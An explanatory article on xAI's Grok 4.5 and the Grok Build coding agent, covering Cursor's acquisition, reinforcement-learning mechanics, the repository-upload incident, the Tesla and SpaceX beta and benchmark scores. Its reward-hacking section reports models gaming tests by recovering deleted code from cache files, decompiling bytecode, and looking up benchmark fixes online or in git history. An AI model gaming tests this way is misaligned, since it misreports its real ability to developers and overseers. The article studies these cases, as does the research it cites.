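Some users objected to the purchase before they knew how Cursor's data had entered Grok. In *Warning*, Penn (2026) urged people without business contracts to ask Cursor to delete their private data before the deal closed. Penn, a data scientist who works in marketing and said he was not a lawyer, argued that the business-transfer clauses in both companies' policies would let xAI take over the existing data without asking users again. He also noted that xAI, unlike Cursor, trained on users' data by default.

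The warning applies most to people who had Privacy Mode off, because Cursor may have stored their sessions for a long time. Cursor keeps much less data from people who had it on. It caches their files temporarily and does not train on them. Deleting a session after Grok 4.5 had trained on it would not remove the session's influence from the model's parameters.

Distrust grew in July, when a security researcher reported that Grok Build was uploading much more of customers' code than its tasks required. SpaceXAI promised to delete all the user data it had received so far, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). In the Cursor forum thread *Share your Thoughts on Grok 4.5!*, one user ruled out using Grok until there was something concrete on privacy. The reply was that Grok Build was a separate SpaceXAI product and that the incident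 did not change how Cursor handled data. That answer was fair in July but became harder to explain to customers once Cursor itself took the name Grok Build.

Other users in the same thread had the opposite reaction. One had turned Privacy Mode off, hoping their work would improve future versions of Grok and Composer. Another was tempted to do so for personal projects, but wanted a separate setting for each project so that code from work would stay private.

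### OpenAI's dispute with Cursor

The purchase also put Cursor's relations with its model suppliers at risk. On 28 August, two weeks after the deal closed, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide new models before then. Their contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The Forbes article OpenAI linked to was about distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI also said it needed to ensure that Astra, its upcoming and more capable model, was used properly.

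Distillation is a particular concern with a product like Cursor because, when a developer chooses an OpenAI model, the session log contains that model's edits and commands. A competitor that trained on the log would be training on OpenAI's outputs, even if it only wanted to learn from the developer. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of this and praised its team. In its announcement of Grok 4.5, Cursor does not say whether it excluded sessions that used other companies' models.

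OpenAI also had commercial reasons to distrust SpaceX, since the two companies sell competing models. Shah and Kalia, in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*, described the decision as an escalation of OpenAI's feud with Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it. Developers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly.

On 12 November, OpenAI extended the deadline. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that reversed the decision (Reuters, *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models*, 2026). The editor, now called Grok Build, offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI credited technical progress by both teams and that the agreement strengthens protections on the use of OpenAI's models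 and their outputs.

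## Reinforcement learning and the Grok Build coding agent

By late June 2026, Grok 4.5 had learned mostly from existing text, first V9's pretraining data and then the records of Cursor's users. It also learned from its own attempts at tasks through reinforcement learning (RL), which Musk said was still improving the model during the private beta.

### Four attempts at one bug

The bug in the hotel's booking software, which leaves the last day of the month out of the income report, would make a reasonable RL task. The training software puts a copy of the code in an isolated container and gives the model the developer's complaint, along with tools for searching, editing and running commands. When the model signals that it has finished, the software runs tests the model hasn't seen. The attempt scores 1 if the reports include the last day of every month and guests still get correct bills, and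 0 otherwise.

The software repeats the task from a fresh copy of the code. The attempts differ because the model draws each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. For example, two of four attempts might change the report's end date and pass, while the other two change the shared function list_days, which repairs the report but charges guests for an extra night.

A common way to learn from such a group is to compare each score with the group's average:

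Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i, r̄ is the average and Aᵢ is called the advantage. The scores 1, 1, 0 and 0 average 0.5, so the passing attempts have an advantage of +0.5 and the failing ones −0.5. The policy gradient then gives the direction in which to adjust the parameters:

g = (1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

G is the number of attempts, and π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ) is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote at position t of attempt i, given the preceding text. ∇ stands for the change in the parameters that would raise the logarithm of that probability fastest. Training makes an attempt's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

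To work this through by hand, reduce each attempt to one choice, between editing the report and editing list_days. The model holds a number for each option, z₁ for the report and z₂ for the function, and turns them into probabilities with the same exponential formula that a mixture-of-experts router uses. Both numbers start at 0, so each option has a probability of 0.5. Raising z₁ increases the log-probability of editing the report at a rate of 0.5 and lowers that of editing the function at the same rate. The gradient for z₁ is therefore

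g₁ = ¼ × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 + (−0.5) × (−0.5) + (−0.5) × (−0.5)] = 0.25

and the gradient for z₂ is −0.25. With a step size of 0.4, z₁ rises to 0.1 and z₂ falls to −0.1. The probability of editing the report goes from 50% to 1 / (1 + e^−0.2), or about 55%.

In a real run, the training software adjusts the whole network slightly after each large batch of tasks. It has no way to identify which token made an attempt succeed, so an unnecessary step in a successful attempt gets the same credit as the edit that fixed the bug. Over enough attempts this mostly averages out, because unnecessary steps also occur in failed attempts.

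### What the developers have disclosed

SpaceXAI has not published the algorithm it used for Grok 4.5. The closest public account is Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes training an earlier coding model with a group-based policy gradient like the one above. Cursor trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, so the two methods may be related, but neither company has confirmed this.

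Many versions of the method also divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which would turn ±0.5 into ±1 in the hotel example. Cursor left that step out because it magnifies trivial differences. If all four attempts pass and one loses 0.02 points for being slow, the raw advantages are −0.015 for the slow attempt and +0.005 for each of the others. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.0087, gives −1.73 and +0.58, so the model would learn to avoid a slow success more strongly than it learned to avoid the failures in the hotel example. Cursor also dropped a step that divides by an attempt's length, because it weakens the penalty on each part of a long failure and can teach a model to make its failed attempts longer.

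SpaceXAI has disclosed more about the scale of its RL, which covered hundreds of thousands of tasks, mainly multi-step software engineering and other technical work. Eight attempts per task, a number chosen only for illustration, would mean more than a million attempts. Some attempts ran for many hours, and learning continued while they ran.

The results of such long attempts can be out of date by the time they finish. If the trainer updated the model every ten minutes, a six-hour attempt would finish 36 versions behind. For Composer 2, Cursor reduced this gap by sending new parameters to the machines during an attempt, so that later tokens came from a newer version. Composer 2 is also a mixture-of-experts model, and small differences in calculation can send a token to different experts during training than during the attempt, so the trainer reused the routing from the attempt.

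SpaceXAI also describes a "strong focus on per-token intelligence", meaning that it wanted the model to solve problems with less text. It does not explain how it trained for this. Cursor's method for Composer 2 was to subtract a penalty for effort from the score:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 2, the penalty simplifies to x / (1 + x). Raising x from 1 to 2 adds 0.167 to the penalty, but raising it from 10 to 11 adds only 0.008, so the model learns to be brief on easy requests without giving up early on hard ones.

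Researchers disagree about how much a model gains from RL. Some argue that it mainly makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find, which would raise its average score but hardly improve the best of several attempts. Cursor found that both measures rose throughout Composer 2's training, including on tasks outside the training set, which suggests that the model also learned to solve new problems. Neither company has published these scores over the course of Grok 4.5's training, so it isn't possible to say how much the model improved between 28 June and its release ten days later.

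### Practice environments built by agents

If every attempt at a task passes, or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from it. With a success rate of p, the chance that four attempts include both passes and failures is

1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴

which is 87.5% when the model solves the task half the time, 18.5% when it solves it 95% of the time, and 3.9% when it solves it 1% of the time. The most useful tasks are therefore ones the model sometimes solves, and they wear out as it improves.

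Cursor reports that models had stopped learning anything from existing tasks, so it had to design many of the problems for Grok 4.5 to be hard enough that even leading models fail at them. "Fail" presumably means that they fail often, since a problem no model can solve is little use under pass-or-fail scoring. Partial credit or larger groups of attempts would help with very hard problems.

A task of this kind needs an environment with working code, data, tools, a fault or a missing feature, and a reliable way to check the result. For Grok 4.5, Cursor's engineers specified the problem and how to verify a solution. Large groups of AI agents then built, tested and refined each environment. According to Cursor, some of these environments would have taken teams of hundreds of engineers months to build. The company says this was one way it used its previous model to speed up work on the next. It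 hasn't said how often the agents produced a faulty environment, or how many environments a person inspected.

Cursor gave an example of synthetic tasks when it described Composer 2.5. An agent takes a codebase with many tests and deletes a feature, leaving the rest working. The model must then rewrite the feature, and the original tests score the result. This method can turn one well-tested project into many tasks without anyone inventing new software.

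Tests can't score everything that SpaceXAI wants from Grok 4.5, which also has to write documents and analyse data. The company used "automated and model-based grading"; in model-based grading, another AI model judges the answer. For Composer 2, Cursor added smaller rewards and penalties for coding style, communication and tool use. For example, it penalised the model for leaving items unfinished on a to-do list it had written. Cursor also had to add rewards when the model developed bad habits during training, such as putting long passages of reasoning in code comments.

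### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. If the hidden tests for the hotel's software checked only March, the model could add a special rule for 31 March and leave every other month wrong. The attempt would score 1, and the policy gradient would make similar tricks more likely.

The deleted-feature tasks had this weakness. In one, Composer 2.5 used a leftover cache file from a type checker, a program that looks for certain kinds of mistakes in code. It worked out the file's format and recovered the definition of a function it was supposed to write again. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Neither solution teaches a model what the task was meant to teach. Cursor caught both with AI monitoring tools.

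Grading by people or models has its own problems. Cursor also trained an earlier Composer model on the reactions of live users, and noticed that models learned to split code into artificially small functions because this improved a measure of complexity. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts a case in which OpenAI trained a model to judge whether answers had a "nerdy" personality. Answers that mentioned goblins scored higher, and several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins noticeably often.

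In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said that a model sometimes notices it is in a fake training environment and tries tricks to get a better reward. This is a good reason to make the environments realistic, and a reason to doubt that a high reward in training will carry over to real work.

The same behaviour can spoil benchmarks. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a Cursor study in which an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. This test uses bugs that open-source projects have already fixed, so the answers are often online. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Usually Opus found the corrected code on the public web. In 9% of attempts it searched the project's saved history,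 which still contained the later fix.

Cursor then removed the history and blocked almost all internet access. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop in the study. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, and OpenAI's models generally lost less than the newer versions of Opus.

These results are less damning for Opus than the 63% figure makes them seem. If Opus had been unable to solve any of the bugs whose fixes it looked up, its score would have fallen to about 32% (87.1 × 0.37). The score fell by only 14 points, so Opus could evidently solve most of them unaided and looked up the answer because that was easier. Some of the drop may not come from cheating, since the restrictions also kept the models from reading ordinary documentation. Jain also notes that attempts at reward hacking became more frequent when the prompt told the model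 to keep working without stopping.

Cursor competes with Anthropic in coding models, but it published a worse result for its own model than for Opus, which makes the study easier to believe. The study did not include Grok 4.5. In the model card, SpaceXAI writes that it ran SWE-Bench Pro with controls against reward hacking, and it links to Jain's article. It gives no score without the controls, so readers can't calculate how much Grok 4.5 would have gained from looking up answers. It also doesn't report how often the model cheated during RL.

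### How Grok Build works

Grok Build first assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads. The context starts with standing instructions, the user's request, and files such as AGENTS.md, where a project's developers write down their conventions. Grok Build then adds the result of each tool call.

For a complex job, the user can start in plan mode. In the hotel example, the model might propose to find where the report gets its dates, correct the end date and run the tests. xAI's *Introducing Grok Build* explains that the user can approve the plan, comment on single steps or rewrite it before work begins. The model then searches the code for list_days, opens the files that use it, makes an edit and runs the tests. Grok Build shows each change as a diff, a display of the lines removed and added, so the user can check it without rereading the whole file.

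On larger jobs the main agent can hand parts of the work to subagents that run at the same time. One might trace the billing code while another examines the reports. According to xAI's *Grok Build*, each subagent has its own context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. The main agent therefore need not read everything the subagents have read. Subagents can also work in separate worktrees, which are parallel copies of the project's files, so that they don't overwrite each other's edits. Someone still has to merge the changes afterwards, and edits that work on their own can fail once merged.

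Programmers can also run Grok Build inside scripts without its visual interface, and extend it with plugins and connections to other software. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, counted 844,530 lines of code in the version that SpaceXAI published, compared with 950,933 in OpenAI's rival tool Codex.

### Training in one harness and working in another

Harnesses give models different tools for the same job. The editing tool in Codex takes a patch, a block of text that marks which lines to remove and add. The editing tool in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, takes a passage of existing code and its replacement. During RL, a model makes a huge number of tool calls in its training harness's format. In another harness, it may still identify the bug correctly but get the format of the edit wrong.

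Small error rates add up over a long task. If a model makes 40 tool calls and each has a 0.5% chance of failing, it finishes the task without an error 82% of the time (0.995⁴⁰). At 2% per call, this falls to 45% (0.98⁴⁰). The model can usually correct a failed call, but doing so uses time and tokens, and it may run out of either.

Besides using different formats, one harness may shorten long error messages that another shows in full, or summarise earlier work at a different point. Cursor trained Composer 2 to write its own summaries when an attempt outgrew the context window, and gave those summaries the same reward as the rest of the attempt. A model with that training could lose some of its advantage in a harness that cuts off old text. Training in the customers' harness, as Cursor did for Composer 2, avoids this problem.

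Neither company has said which harness or harnesses it used in RL for Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI used Grok Build for several tests in the model card, including an internal test of AI development work in which rival models also had to use Grok Build. Those rivals may have been at a disadvantage, just as Grok 4.5 may have been in the DeepSWE run that used a small outside harness.

Grok Build has some support for models that work differently. Willison found that it contains versions of the tools from both Codex and OpenCode. He thought Grok Build could switch between the sets, perhaps depending on a user's existing settings, but wasn't confident he understood how.

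### The repository uploads

Any cloud coding agent must send the model the code it is working on. On 12 July, four days after the release of Grok 4.5, *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026) showed that Grok Build was sending far more than that. The pseudonymous researcher tested version 0.2.93 on an ordinary consumer account, routing its traffic through a program that recorded every request and planting unique markers in files to see which files left the computer.

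The traffic went through two channels, one for the conversation with the model and one for sending files to a company storage bucket on Google Cloud. In a test on a repository of about 12 gigabytes of random files that the model never read, the conversation channel carried 192 kilobytes. The storage channel carried 5.10 GiB, about 27,800 times as much, before the researcher stopped recording. Axios gave the ratio as about 26,000, probably from rounded figures.

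The size of the upload shows that Grok Build sent files the model hadn't used, but a smaller test is better evidence of what it sent. The researcher told the agent to reply "OK" and not open any files. Grok Build still uploaded the whole repository as a Git bundle, a single file that holds a project and its saved history. The researcher recovered the full text of a file the agent had been told not to open from the intercepted bundle, then got the same result with a second, unrelated project.

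When Grok Build read a .env file, where programmers often keep passwords and access keys, it sent the contents to the company unredacted through both channels. The researcher tested this with fake passwords. The bundle could also expose passwords that a programmer deleted years ago, because a project's history can still contain them. The Hacker News advised users to replace any credential that Grok Build could have sent, including deleted ones.

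Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the uploads. The setting controlled whether the company could train on the data, and the researcher found no evidence either way about training. The report does not establish whether Grok Build uploaded files that Git was set to ignore. In a reply to cereblab's report, a user named wetlink reported finding records of 339 queued uploads on another machine, including a session in which the "repository" was the user's entire home directory. The Hacker News reported that Claude Code and Codex sent no such bundles in the researcher's comparison.

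The uploads stopped on 13 July, although the researcher was still running the same version of the program. The company's server had begun sending an instruction to disable them, and there were no uploads in six further tests. This method was quick, but it also meant that SpaceXAI could turn the uploads back on without an update. A separate analysis found that the upload code was still present in version 0.2.99.

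The company responded on X but did not issue a security advisory. It said it never stored code from business customers with zero-data-retention agreements, and it directed other users to the `/privacy` command. cereblab tested the command and found that it changed how long the company kept data but not what the program sent. Musk went further and promised to delete everything uploaded so far, but outsiders had no way to check whether this was done.

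In a later statement, which Willison quotes, the company acknowledged that it had kept data by default during the early beta, and said it had switched this off for all users from 12 July. It also said it had respected the choice of users who disabled uploads. That is hard to reconcile with the researcher's test unless the company meant a different setting from "Improve the model". The program's configuration file did contain another setting, but few users would have looked for it. The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* reported that xAI had marketed the tool as not transmitting code.

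SpaceXAI published Grok Build's source code on 15 July under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change it. SpaceXAI's *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026) presents this as a way to make the harness more reliable and does not mention the uploads. Users can now compile the program themselves and connect it to a model on their own computers, without sending their code elsewhere. Willison found remnants of the upload code, including a function that now only returns an error. The repository began with a single commit, the unit in which Git records changes, so its history does not show when or why the company added the uploads. SpaceXAI had not explained this or said how many users the uploads affected.

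## The private beta at SpaceX and Tesla

Musk did not say when the private beta of Grok 4.5 began. xAI finished V9 in late May and released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, so the beta lasted between ten days and about six weeks. According to Electrek's *Musk tells Tesla staff to switch to Grok* (2026), Tesla had been testing beta versions of Grok for months by then, so its engineers must have tried earlier models too.

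Most of the detail concerns Tesla and comes from people who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. Electrek's *Tesla caps employee AI spending at $200/week except for Grok* relays their account. Tesla engineers became early testers of unreleased versions of Grok and of Cursor's model Composer. Andrew Milich, a product lead at xAI, ran feedback discussions in Tesla's internal Teams channels. Electrek doesn't give version numbers, so it's unclear whether these discussions covered Grok 4.5.

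Tesla's staff get AI models through an internal platform called Bottle Rocket. According to AskFuzz's summary of the same reporting, it offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Cursor, including unreleased versions. In the spring, Tesla began restricting access to models outside the platform on company laptops and networks. Grok 4.5 therefore probably reached Tesla's engineers through Bottle Rocket, but this is an inference from how Tesla handled other models.

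Less is known about the beta at SpaceX. In April, Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok for technical work because rival tools were more effective. Some xAI staff were using Claude for coding. By late June, SpaceX had sent dozens of senior engineers from its Starlink satellite service and Starship rocket programme to join the Grok team, according to King of Computer Media's *SpaceXAI Unveils Grok 4.5* (2026). Some testers at SpaceX may therefore have been judging the work of former colleagues.

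Reports on the trial do not name any faults that testers found or fixes that followed. Noqta's *xAI's Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta at SpaceX and Tesla* (2026) repeats a remark from another news site, Crypto Briefing, that use at the two companies was "feeding back beneficial improvements", but gives no example.

### Which teams had access

Noqta also reported that only engineering and manufacturing teams could use the model. No first-hand source supports this. Musk's post mentions the two companies but no teams, and Noqta credits its story to Crypto Briefing, not to anyone at SpaceX or Tesla. The same article lists Grok 4.4 among xAI's releases, although xAI apparently never released it. Noqta's list of test areas, which includes rocket trajectories and autonomous driving, appears to be its own interpretation of Crypto Briefing's phrase "real-world applications".

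The claim that engineering, manufacturing and software teams had access may have begun as a prediction. On 29 June the Chinese financial news site 金融界 wrote in *AI迭代再提速！马斯克披露Grok 4.5已在SpaceX(SPCX.US)和特斯拉(TSLA.US)内部测试* (2026) that testing inside the two companies could expose the model to large-scale engineering, manufacturing and software work before its wider release. Another writer could easily have turned that into a list of the teams with access. Engineers were the obvious people to test a programming model, and Electrek describes Tesla's testers as engineers, but the evidence for manufacturing teams is much weaker.

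### What testers can find

When the model fails at a tester's task, the harness can record the session, and the tester can add a rating or a complaint. The developer then tries to reproduce the failure, decides whether the model or the software around it was at fault, fixes the problem and runs the task again.

Suppose a bolt-tightening station in a car factory takes five readings of the turning force on each bolt and stops the production line if the highest is above 55 newton metres. An engineer tells the model, "Station 14 keeps stopping for bolts that are fine." The readings for one of these bolts are 50, 50, 70, 50 and 50. The model changes the station's program to use the average, which is 54, and the line stops no more often than it should.

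A benchmark built from this task might contain ten false alarms that the program must ignore and ten overtightened bolts, with readings of about 60 throughout, for which it must still stop the line. The model's change would pass all twenty tests.

But the engineer knows that a technician replaced the sensor on Monday and that the false alarms began that afternoon. The new sensor has a loose cable. The model should have asked what had changed at the station and left the code alone, but the benchmark would score that as a failure. The edit is also dangerous, because a bolt that was briefly overtightened could produce the same five readings and would now pass.

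xAI could work out from the session record why the model didn't ask. If the model couldn't access the factory's maintenance log, engineers could connect the harness to it, perhaps the same day. If the model had read the log but didn't use it, they could write reinforcement learning tasks in which the best response is to ask a question. Training on those tasks and checking the result takes longer, so testers who joined in late June may have influenced Grok 4.6 more than Grok 4.5.

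There is a good case for starting with SpaceX and Tesla. Their engineers can tell a correct fix from one that only looks correct, and much of their code is private, so the answers are unlikely to be in a model's pretraining data. xAI could also withdraw the model from a known group of employees far more easily than from the public. But even with few users, an accident could be large, because a coding agent at Tesla may edit software that goes into a great many cars. Tesla's own reviews and tests are the safeguard against this.

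### Tesla's position as a separate company

SpaceX is testing its own product, but when Tesla's engineers test Grok, Tesla's shareholders pay for their time and SpaceX's shareholders get most of the benefit. Tesla has a small financial interest in the result because it invested $2 billion in xAI, according to Electrek. That is less than 1% of the $250 billion at which SpaceX valued xAI in February.

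Tesla's spending rules also favoured the beta. In June the company told staff that from 6 July they would need approval to spend more than $200 a week on AI. Software engineers had often been using thousands of dollars' worth of tokens a week. The Information reported, citing two people, that the limit did not count beta versions of xAI products. So on 6 and 7 July, the last two days before the release, an engineer who had reached the limit could have continued with Grok 4.5 but would have needed permission to use Claude. It is less clear whether Grok 4.5 stayed exempt once it was no longer a beta, although Electrek still described Grok as exempt on 10 July.

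Electrek called the arrangement self-dealing because Musk was steering one company's staff towards a product of another company he runs. But the exemption may exist because xAI did not charge Tesla for beta versions, which would leave no spending to count. Electrek treats the exempt use as income for Musk's other company but does not report a price.

On Friday 10 July, Musk sent Tesla's staff a memo telling them to switch to Grok "when possible", citing its lower token costs, and asking engineers to email him their feedback. The next day he objected to reports that he had ordered the change. Basenor's *Grok 4.5 Explained* (2026), an article by a seller of Tesla accessories, quotes his reply on X that he had asked SpaceX and Tesla to try the model, "not use it no matter what!" He added that they should keep using other models where those did better. The reply is milder than the memo, and a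 Tesla engineer who read both could reasonably be unsure which one a manager would follow.

The reports don't include the terms for what xAI could store from Tesla's sessions or train on. Tesla had warned its staff not to put confidential data into unapproved systems, but Bottle Rocket was the approved one. The terms would matter a lot if testers used Grok Build, which was uploading some customers' entire repositories until 13 July. It isn't public whether Tesla had a zero-data-retention agreement, under which SpaceXAI says it never stored code. SpaceX had less reason to worry about its own subsidiary, though US export rules restrict who may see technical data about rockets, even inside the company.

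### What the trial says about the model's quality

According to Basenor, Musk said that engineers at Tesla and SpaceX found Grok 4.5 "genuinely useful". Basenor argues that if the model performs well at these companies, it has passed a harder test than any public benchmark. That argument would be strong if the companies had published the tasks and the success rate, but the public has only a summary from Musk, who runs both companies and sells the model. Testers who write to him directly also have a reason to soften their criticism.

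The unfavourable evidence is also limited. Four people told The Information that Grok was unpopular at Tesla and that many employees used Claude. Anonymous sources have less reason to flatter Musk, but four people can't speak for a company as large as Tesla. Their account also appeared before the release, so it may largely reflect experience with older versions of Grok.

Even a published success rate could mislead if engineers chose which tasks to give each model. In this invented example, Claude is better at both easy and hard tasks, but engineers give it most of the hard ones:

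| Model | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 76 of 100 |
| Claude | 27 of 30 (90%) | 35 of 70 (50%) | 62 of 100 |

Grok is 14 points ahead overall despite being 10 points behind on each kind of task. Musk has encouraged this division of work. In a post that Electrek quotes, he conceded that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was better than Grok 4.5 but wrote that "most tasks don't require Fable-level capability". Engineers who follow that advice will send Grok the easier tasks.

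Tesla could have avoided the problem by assigning tasks to models at random and having engineers judge the results without knowing which model produced them. Bottle Rocket already had the rival models, so this comparison would have been fairly easy to run. If Tesla or xAI ran one, they have not published it.

### Rules for models before release

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to some uses of a model inside the company that makes it. Large developers must assess whether internal use of their frontier models could cause a catastrophe, for instance because a model evades human oversight. They must send the state a summary of these assessments, normally every three months. The law's definition of catastrophic risk, which xAI (2025) quotes in its safety framework, requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more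 than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few listed dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon.

Grok 4.5 may not fall under the law, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later stages such as reinforcement learning. If V9 has 100 billion active parameters and xAI pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens, Grok 4.5 would exceed that threshold only if its later training took several times as much computing as its pretraining. V9 may have more active parameters than that, and SpaceXAI has not published the total.

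The law also requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, that is, when they make it available to a third party. Tesla is a third party, but the law makes an exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. The beta would fit this exception if Tesla was genuinely testing the model, but less well if its engineers were mainly using Grok for their everyday work.

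xAI's framework, dated 30 December 2025, has only one sentence on risk reviews for internal use. The company wrote that it reviews catastrophic risks "like oversight evasion before extensive rollout". It did not define "extensive" or explain whether use at Tesla counts as internal. The framework does allow xAI to give trusted partners more of a model's abilities than the public gets, which would cover a private beta.

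Under xAI's limits for deployment, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. xAI did not specify whether a model has to meet these limits before a private beta. xAI also relies partly on watching the public use Grok on X to discover risks, which it can't do while a model is available only inside two companies.

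At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. For Grok 4.5, the full 30 days would have begun on 8 June, almost three weeks before Musk announced the beta. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and a voluntary framework would not have stopped xAI from starting a trial with its own engineers first.

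News reports on the beta do not mention a risk review by xAI, a summary sent to California or government access to the model. Noqta says access to Grok 4.5 was limited because of corporate ownership, whereas the government had to approve each preview customer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A private review is still possible, since California's public records law does not cover the summaries that developers send to the state.

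## How Grok 4.5 compares with Claude Opus

When Musk compared Grok 4.5 with Opus on 28 June, he could have meant any of several models. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Opus 4.7 on 16 April and Opus 4.8 on 28 May, according to its product page *Claude Opus 4.8*.

Musk was more specific and more modest at the release. Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* quotes a post in which he called it "an Opus-class model", and Peers quotes him describing it as "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.7 but much faster. SpaceXAI's launch chart and model card both make a harder comparison, measuring Grok 4.5 against Opus 4.8.

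### Fable 5 and the US order

By June, Opus was no longer Anthropic's best model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that on 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, which it said surpassed all its earlier releases. A few trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defending computer systems.

Three days later the US government put both models under export controls, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. After government approval on 26 June, some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5. The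 government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Opus 4.8 was therefore the strongest Anthropic model available to ordinary customers on the day of Musk's post, which makes it a fair comparison. Musk has not said that the order influenced him, and he might well have chosen Opus anyway because Fable 5 was further ahead.

By the release on 8 July, Fable 5 had been back for a week. SpaceXAI included it in most of the model card's comparisons, and Fable 5 beats Grok 4.5 there by 17 points on the newer version of DeepSWE and almost 16 on SWE-Bench Pro. Axios reported that SpaceXAI did not claim to have overtaken its competitors' largest and latest models.

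The card labels Fable 5's results "with fallback". When Fable 5's safety filters block a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8, so Opus 4.8 may have done some of the work behind Fable 5's scores.

### The scores in the model card

SpaceXAI took many of the results in the card from other companies. The table, from the 20 July revision, shows the main tests on which SpaceXAI compared Grok 4.5 with Opus 4.8. Scores are percentages except in the last row.

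| Test | Grok 4.5 | Opus 4.8 | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.0 | 62.0 | 55.8 | Artificial Analysis, with each model in its developer's harness |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 53.0 | 59.0 | Datacurve, with both models in the same harness |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 64.7 | 69.2 | Grok's developers for Grok, Anthropic for Opus |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 78.0 | 84.4 | Cursor reported the runs; source of the Opus score not stated |
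| SWE-Marathon | 29.0 | 26.0 | Not stated |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.3 | 78.9 | SpaceXAI for Grok, in Grok Build; published figure for Opus |
| FrontierSWE | 78 | 73 | Public leaderboard, with Grok in SpaceXAI's command-line harness |
| GDPval-AA v2 (rating) | 1535 | 1600 | Artificial Analysis, in its own harness |

Grok 4.5 ran at "high" effort in all of these tests, and Opus 4.8 at "max". The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. On DeepSWE v1.1, Opus 4.8 scores 49% at medium effort, 52% at high, 54% at the next level up and 59% at max, so SpaceXAI compared Grok with Opus at its best. Grok's 53% is a point above Opus at high effort, but each company defines its own settings, so two settings with the same name may not involve the same amount of reasoning.

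SWE-Bench Pro contains 1,865 problems from 41 actively maintained software projects. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) describes tasks that could take a professional engineer hours or days and often require changes to several files. The model gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and its change must pass tests to count as a solution.

Anthropic reported Opus 4.8's score of 69.2% itself, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic ships Claude Opus 4.8 as a "modest but tangible improvement"*, published at the model's release. Cursor also says it used self-reported scores for other companies' models. SpaceXAI ran Grok with controls against reward hacking, and Anthropic may have used different ones.

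Grok's real deficit may be larger than 4.5 points. Opus 4.8 still scored 73.0% under the strict controls in Cursor's study, so the gap is 8.3 points if SpaceXAI tested Grok under the same conditions, which it does not confirm.

SWE-Bench Multilingual contains similar problems in a range of programming languages. Grok trails by 6.4 points on this benchmark, its largest deficit among the coding tests in the table.

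GDPval-AA covers office work. The models produce documents, analyses and other files of the kind that people in many occupations deliver, and judges compare two models' work on the same task. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 220 tasks for the current version. The results of the comparisons produce an Elo rating, the system that chess players use. On the standard Elo scale, the expected share of wins for a model that is d points ahead is

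E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The card puts Opus 4.8 65 points ahead of Grok 4.5, so the judges should prefer Opus's work about 59% of the time. On release day, Artificial Analysis rated Grok at 1543, slightly higher than the card does, which reduces Opus's expected share to 58%.

### Why the DeepSWE result reversed

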